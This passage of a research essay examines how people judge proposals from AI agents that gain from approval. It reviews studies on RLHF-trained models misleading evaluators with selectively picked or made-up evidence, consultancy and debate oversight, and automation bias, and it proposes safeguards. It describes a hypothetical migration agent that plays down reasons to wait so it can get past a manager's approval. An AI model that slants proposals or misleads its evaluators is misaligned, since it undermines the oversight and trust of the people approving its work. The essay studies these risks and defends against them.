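People might also discount an AI's words too little because they don't think of software as having motives. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared customers' responses to offers from AI and human agents. Customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI, but they responded more favorably to a better-than-expected offer when it came from a person.

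One of their examples is a customer who takes an Uber downtown and finds that the ride home will cost three times as much. The price might seem greedy if a person had set it. Customers tended to think that an AI had neither selfish nor kind intentions, so they punished it less for a bad offer and gave it less credit for a good one. The researchers call this a "blind spot", because the company that runs the pricing software still wants the money, even if the software may feel no greed. The manager would have the same blind spot if she trusted the migration agent because software can't be ambitious, and forgot that its developer had trained it on approvals.

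This result predates ChatGPT and concerns reactions to an offer rather than belief in what an AI says. Garvey and colleagues also found that people saw stronger intentions in an AI that looked more human. Today's chatbots converse much more like people, so users might be more suspicious of them than participants were of a pricing system.

Pointing out a profit motive may reverse the AI's advantage. According to Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Matthew Farmer and Dustin Harding found in 2026 that explicit signals of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products an AI recommends, relative to products a human recommends. Tannenbaum also cites 2023 research by Adelle Yang and colleagues on the commercial penalty for a sales AI that seems to pursue profit single-mindedly. Perhaps people assume that a salesperson on commission still cares a little about the customer, but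 don't assume the same of an AI.

That seems to conflict with the result for the bank's chatbot, which lost no influence when investors learned of the bank's interest. But those investors had to choose one of two providers, so they couldn't express distrust by paying less or buying nothing, as a shopper can.

Greubel and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. The bank's chatbot had more influence than these advisers. It raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. In an exploratory comparison, people who said they worked as financial advisers did better than the other human advisers but still had less influence than the AI.

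Investors may have suspected the chatbot less, or it may have argued better. Greubel and colleagues think better arguments are the more likely explanation, because the chatbot's transcripts scored higher for persuasiveness and the scores accounted for much of the gap. However, GPT-5 mini both powered the chatbot and scored the transcripts, and it may score its own style of argument too highly. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers would need to show people the same advice with the same disclosed interest and vary only whether it seemed to come from a person or an AI.

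Low suspicion of an AI might also come from experience. Tannenbaum examined GPT-family models' first replies to 279 requests for buying advice between 2023 and 2025. Sixty-three used recommendation language, but none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Someone used to assistants like these could reasonably expect advice rather than a sales pitch. Tannenbaum argues for separate, specialized sales agents, and Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to one, so the company has an interest in the distinction between advice and sales. The study also didn't measure what buyers suspected.

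That expectation can become outdated as soon as a company changes the chatbot's instructions. In a test with five invented buying decisions, Tannenbaum told a model to act either as a general assistant or as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases and the assistant in two, but each clearly recommended the right product in only three. One buyer thought they might outgrow an office after six months, yet the sales version recommended a 24-month contract over a six-month one. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

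A lack of sales talk is also weak evidence that an assistant is neutral. Tannenbaum counted phrases such as "however" and "keep in mind" as signs of qualified advice, and 109 of the 279 replies contained at least one. In Salvi and colleagues' conversations, caveats about the other books were the tactic that best predicted that people would choose a sponsored book.

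## People judging proposals and answers from an AI that gains by approval

Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered readers toward certain books because the researchers told it to. The migration agent has no such instruction, but training on approvals could slant its proposals without anyone intending it.

### How software can gain from a yes

An AI system can have an interest in approval without having wishes. It has one if approval affects what the system does next, or what its operator earns, in a way that makes wording that wins approval more common.

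Training can directly teach an AI to use framings that win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If managers said yes more often after reading "97% of records transfer cleanly", the agent would learn to use that wording more. The wording that wins approval may not be the most flattering, however. If managers were more likely to approve proposals that admitted one small flaw, the agent would learn to admit one small flaw. The manager can't tell from the proposal how training shaped its wording and would have to learn that from the developer.

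An agent can also gain from approval because it can't continue its task without it. Suppose the manager tells the agent to move the records, and the software blocks it until she clicks "approve". Her approval is a step toward finishing the task, even if nobody trained the agent on approvals. This gives the agent an incentive to stress reasons to go ahead now and leave out reasons to wait. The incentive is weaker if the task counts as finished only when the records work afterwards, because approval of a bad plan wouldn't achieve that. The manager knows about the approval step, but she may think of it only as her safeguard, not as something the agent has to get past.

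The company that operates the agent may also earn a fee each time it runs. The fee favors wording that leads to more and larger jobs, such as praise for moving everything at once when a small repair would do. The manager can find the fee in a contract or price list. If she allows for it, she may feel that she has accounted for the incentives behind the agent's wording, even though training on approvals may have shaped that wording more.

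### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

The rewards imitated human judgment. For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

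Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading task had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes each and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
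|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved more of them. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

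The evaluators don't seem to have been careless. They used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Those programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent and used evidence that was selectively picked or made up. Only the selective picking is emphasis framing, since inventing evidence goes well beyond it.

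Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models saw no passage at all, so they could only reward an argument for sounding good. This setup could teach a model to be persuasive, with little chance of teaching it to answer correctly.

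They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two setups.

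Their criticism makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, though the evaluators were still fooled. But the migration agent's training may resemble the flawed version. The manager approves a plan before anyone knows what will happen to the records. If the developer rewards the agent for her approval and never for the outcome, the reward is little evidence of whether the plan was good. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish feedback from annotators, which standard RLHF uses, from feedback from users. They say that optimizing for users' feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

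Wen and colleagues didn't vary what evaluators knew about the training, so their experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped.

### One AI that may be defending the wrong answer

Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems use a setup called "consultancy". An expert argues for one of two answers, and a judge can ask questions before choosing. The expert is assigned the correct answer half the time. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate, in which two experts defend opposite answers. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

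The judges had some reason to be wary. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) drew its experts and judges from the same group of 19 people, so the judges presumably knew that a consultant might be defending a wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) told judges to trust only quotations that software had verified, and the judges didn't know which side the consultant was on. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave both the consultant and the judge the rules of the task.

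| Study | Judges | Consultant | Accuracy without the consultant | Accuracy with the consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 49% |
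| Carro and colleagues | AI (Claude Sonnet 4) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 77% |

In the first two studies, the questions were about a story that only the consultant could read, and the consultant could quote from it. People did much better with this one-sided help than without it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges would have been about 18 percentage points less accurate if they had ignored the consultant, which shows how much accuracy people can lose by discounting a speaker too heavily.

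Carro and colleagues asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the consultant had no private text to quote. Human judges were no more accurate after hearing from the consultant. They may have ignored it, or it may have misled about as many people as it helped. The AI judge would clearly have done better if it had ignored the consultant.

In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at fooling people in 2023. People chose correctly 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its bad arguments revealed that the answer was wrong. Newer models' arguments probably don't reveal this as easily. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

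Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes with human consultants. In 52% of these mistakes, the judge hadn't gotten the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judges could ask questions and knew the two possible answers, but the manager might not know to ask about the oldest customers.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the consultant choose which answer to defend. This is more realistic, because a real agent doesn't deliberately defend a bad plan half the time. The judges, all of them AIs, were as convinced when the consultant had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. So a weaker AI screening the agent's proposals for the manager's company might pass the bad ones as readily as the good ones.

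None of these experiments compared judges who knew that the consultant might be wrong with judges who didn't, so the results show how well wary judges did but not how much their wariness helped.

### An adviser that is always wrong

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a setting that can produce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. People might lose this tendency with experience if the machine keeps being wrong.

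*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first three experiments, the AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

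The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but didn't mention that the adviser had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation. Some had learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others had received no feedback.

| Fifth question | Feedback | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
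|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently answered correctly | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently answered correctly | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to discount the AI's advice when they got feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to whether they followed the AI. The first two rows come from separate experiments, but the last two come from a single experiment in which Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, and the pattern was the same.

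In the experiment that used questions participants were unsure about, those without feedback rated the always-wrong AI as incorrect more often than the always-right one, at 4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale. But they followed both equally.

Even with feedback, people had trouble telling why the AI was wrong. They gave almost the same rating to the idea that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to the idea that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). An adviser who gains from approval will usually err in the direction that gets it. A manager who mistakes this for incompetence, which can cause errors in either direction, won't know which way to correct.

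Feedback might even make flattering framing more effective. If the agent's "97%" proves accurate in ten migrations, the agent has a perfect record, even if it left out the most important fact every time. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, where everyone got feedback, 90% of participants adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation if it had been right in all four earlier ones, compared with 55% if it had been right in two of them.

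That experiment also included human advisers. Across all the conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', so it may have argued better. As with the bank's chatbot, we can't conclude that people were less suspicious of it because it was an AI.

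An approver can also put off deciding, but may be less likely to do so when an AI's answer is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people hard questions about details in films and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined 32% of the time when they couldn't consult the AI and 2% of the time when they could. When people earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, the figures were 41% and 8%.

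For the manager, the equivalent of saying "I don't know" would be to leave the proposal unapproved and ask which 300 records will fail. The AI in the film experiments had nothing to gain from the answers, so we don't know whether people would be more willing to wait if they knew that an AI did.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied all three factors: whether the same plan was described favorably or unfavorably, whether people knew of the proposer's interest, and whether the proposer was a person or an AI. Greubel and colleagues came close, but they didn't vary how the adviser described the same fund.

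Such an experiment could use proposals for past migrations, where the researchers know how long the repairs took. Each participant would read one proposal, which would say either that 97% of records transfer cleanly or that 300 of 10,000 will need repair. The researchers would tell half the participants that the proposer gains from approval. They would also attribute the proposal to either a human colleague or an AI agent and keep the rest of the text identical, so that better arguments couldn't explain a difference in how participants respond to the human and the AI. Participants would then estimate the repair hours and decide whether to approve.

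Suppose, as before, that the best estimate is 40 hours and that, whoever the proposer is, participants who don't know about the proposer's interest expect 25 or 55 hours, depending on the wording. The table shows possible results for participants who do know. Each pair of numbers gives the estimate after the favorable wording, then the unfavorable one.

| Human proposer | AI proposer | Likely interpretation |
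|---|---|---|
| 25 and 55 hours | 25 and 55 hours | People do not use what they know about the interest |
| 35 and 45 hours | 25 and 55 hours | People correct for a person's interest but not for an AI's |
| 35 and 65 hours | 35 and 65 hours | People become more pessimistic, but the wording has as much effect as before |
| 35 and 45 hours | 70 and 70 hours | People correct for a person's interest and over-discount the AI's proposal |

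If participants' estimates moved closer together but they still approved much more often after the favorable wording, they would resemble the shoppers in Keren's butcher experiment.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 hours within each group, and knowing about the proposer's interest halves the framing effect. The researchers would then need about 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. They would need about 2,000 to detect that it happens only with human proposers.

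They could also test emphasis framing by leaving the oldest customers out of some proposals and counting how many participants ask whose records will fail.

### What might help the manager

The company could require every proposal to give both figures, such as "97% of records transfer cleanly, and 300 of 10,000 will need repair." Giving the full result removed the framing effect in Kühberger's experiment. The manager should probably see both figures before she forms an opinion, since few people in McKenzie and colleagues' ground-beef experiment changed their ratings when they compared the descriptions afterwards. Neither experiment included a speaker with a stake in the outcome, so this requirement is untested in that situation.

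Both figures still leave out the oldest customers. The company could also have the agent argue against its own plan. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a similar arrangement called "double consultancy", in which the judge gets arguments for both answers but no rebuttals. Comparing it with debate shows how much the rebuttals add. But an agent that gains from approval also gains by arguing badly against its own plan.

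Having someone without a stake restate the plan would avoid that problem. In the closest test of this, the SPIIN trial, clinicians rated treatments slightly lower after reading abstracts rewritten without spin. The researchers who rewrote them could check each abstract against the published results. Someone restating the migration plan would likewise need to see the customer records, because a restatement based only on the proposal would miss anything the agent left out.

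The debate experiments suggest that a second party can help even if it has a stake, provided its stake is on the other side. An opponent gains by finding what the first speaker left out. In Michael and colleagues' study, human judges were right 84% of the time with two opposing human experts and 74% of the time with a single consultant. In Khan and colleagues' study, where the experts were AI models, the figures were 88% and 78%. The approach depends on a capable opponent, though. In Michael and colleagues' study, debate between two copies of GPT-4 worked no better than consultancy with one.

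If the company uses an AI to restate the plan, it should probably choose a different model from the one that wrote it. Carro and colleagues had groups of seven AI judges discuss their answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in groups that mixed several models but fell from 51% to 48% in groups of copies of one model, though the drop could be due to chance. These models judged answers rather than restating plans, so this is only indirect evidence.

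The company could also tell the manager how the agent's proposals usually affect managers' estimates. It would compare past estimates with the actual repair times and print the result on each new proposal: "Managers who read this agent's proposals have underestimated repair times by 15 hours, on average." She would then know the direction and size of the bias, which Wilson and Brekke say a correction requires.

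None of the studies here tested such a statement. Cain and Moore's warnings about suggested numbers gave the direction of the bias but not its size, and they were ineffective. Jones and colleagues' participants did learn from feedback, but they saw the correct answer to each question, not an average.

Correcting for the average bias can also leave every manager's estimate wrong. Suppose the agent's wording lowers half of the managers' estimates by 30 hours and doesn't affect the rest. The average bias is 15 hours, so everyone adds 15. The average estimate is now correct, but half of the managers are 15 hours too low and the other half are 15 hours too high. Their average error is still 15 hours, although nobody is off by 30 anymore.

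The company would also have to recalculate the figure whenever the developer retrained the agent, which might have learned to compensate for the correction.

The manager could also rely less on the proposal and more on tests. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a procedure in which a person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. For the migration, a check could be a trial run on some of the records.

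The trial's result would depend heavily on which records were chosen. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 records belong to the oldest customers, and all 300 failures are among them. A trial with 100 records chosen at random from the whole database would produce about three failures, as the agent's figure implies. A trial with 100 of the oldest customers' records would produce about 30.
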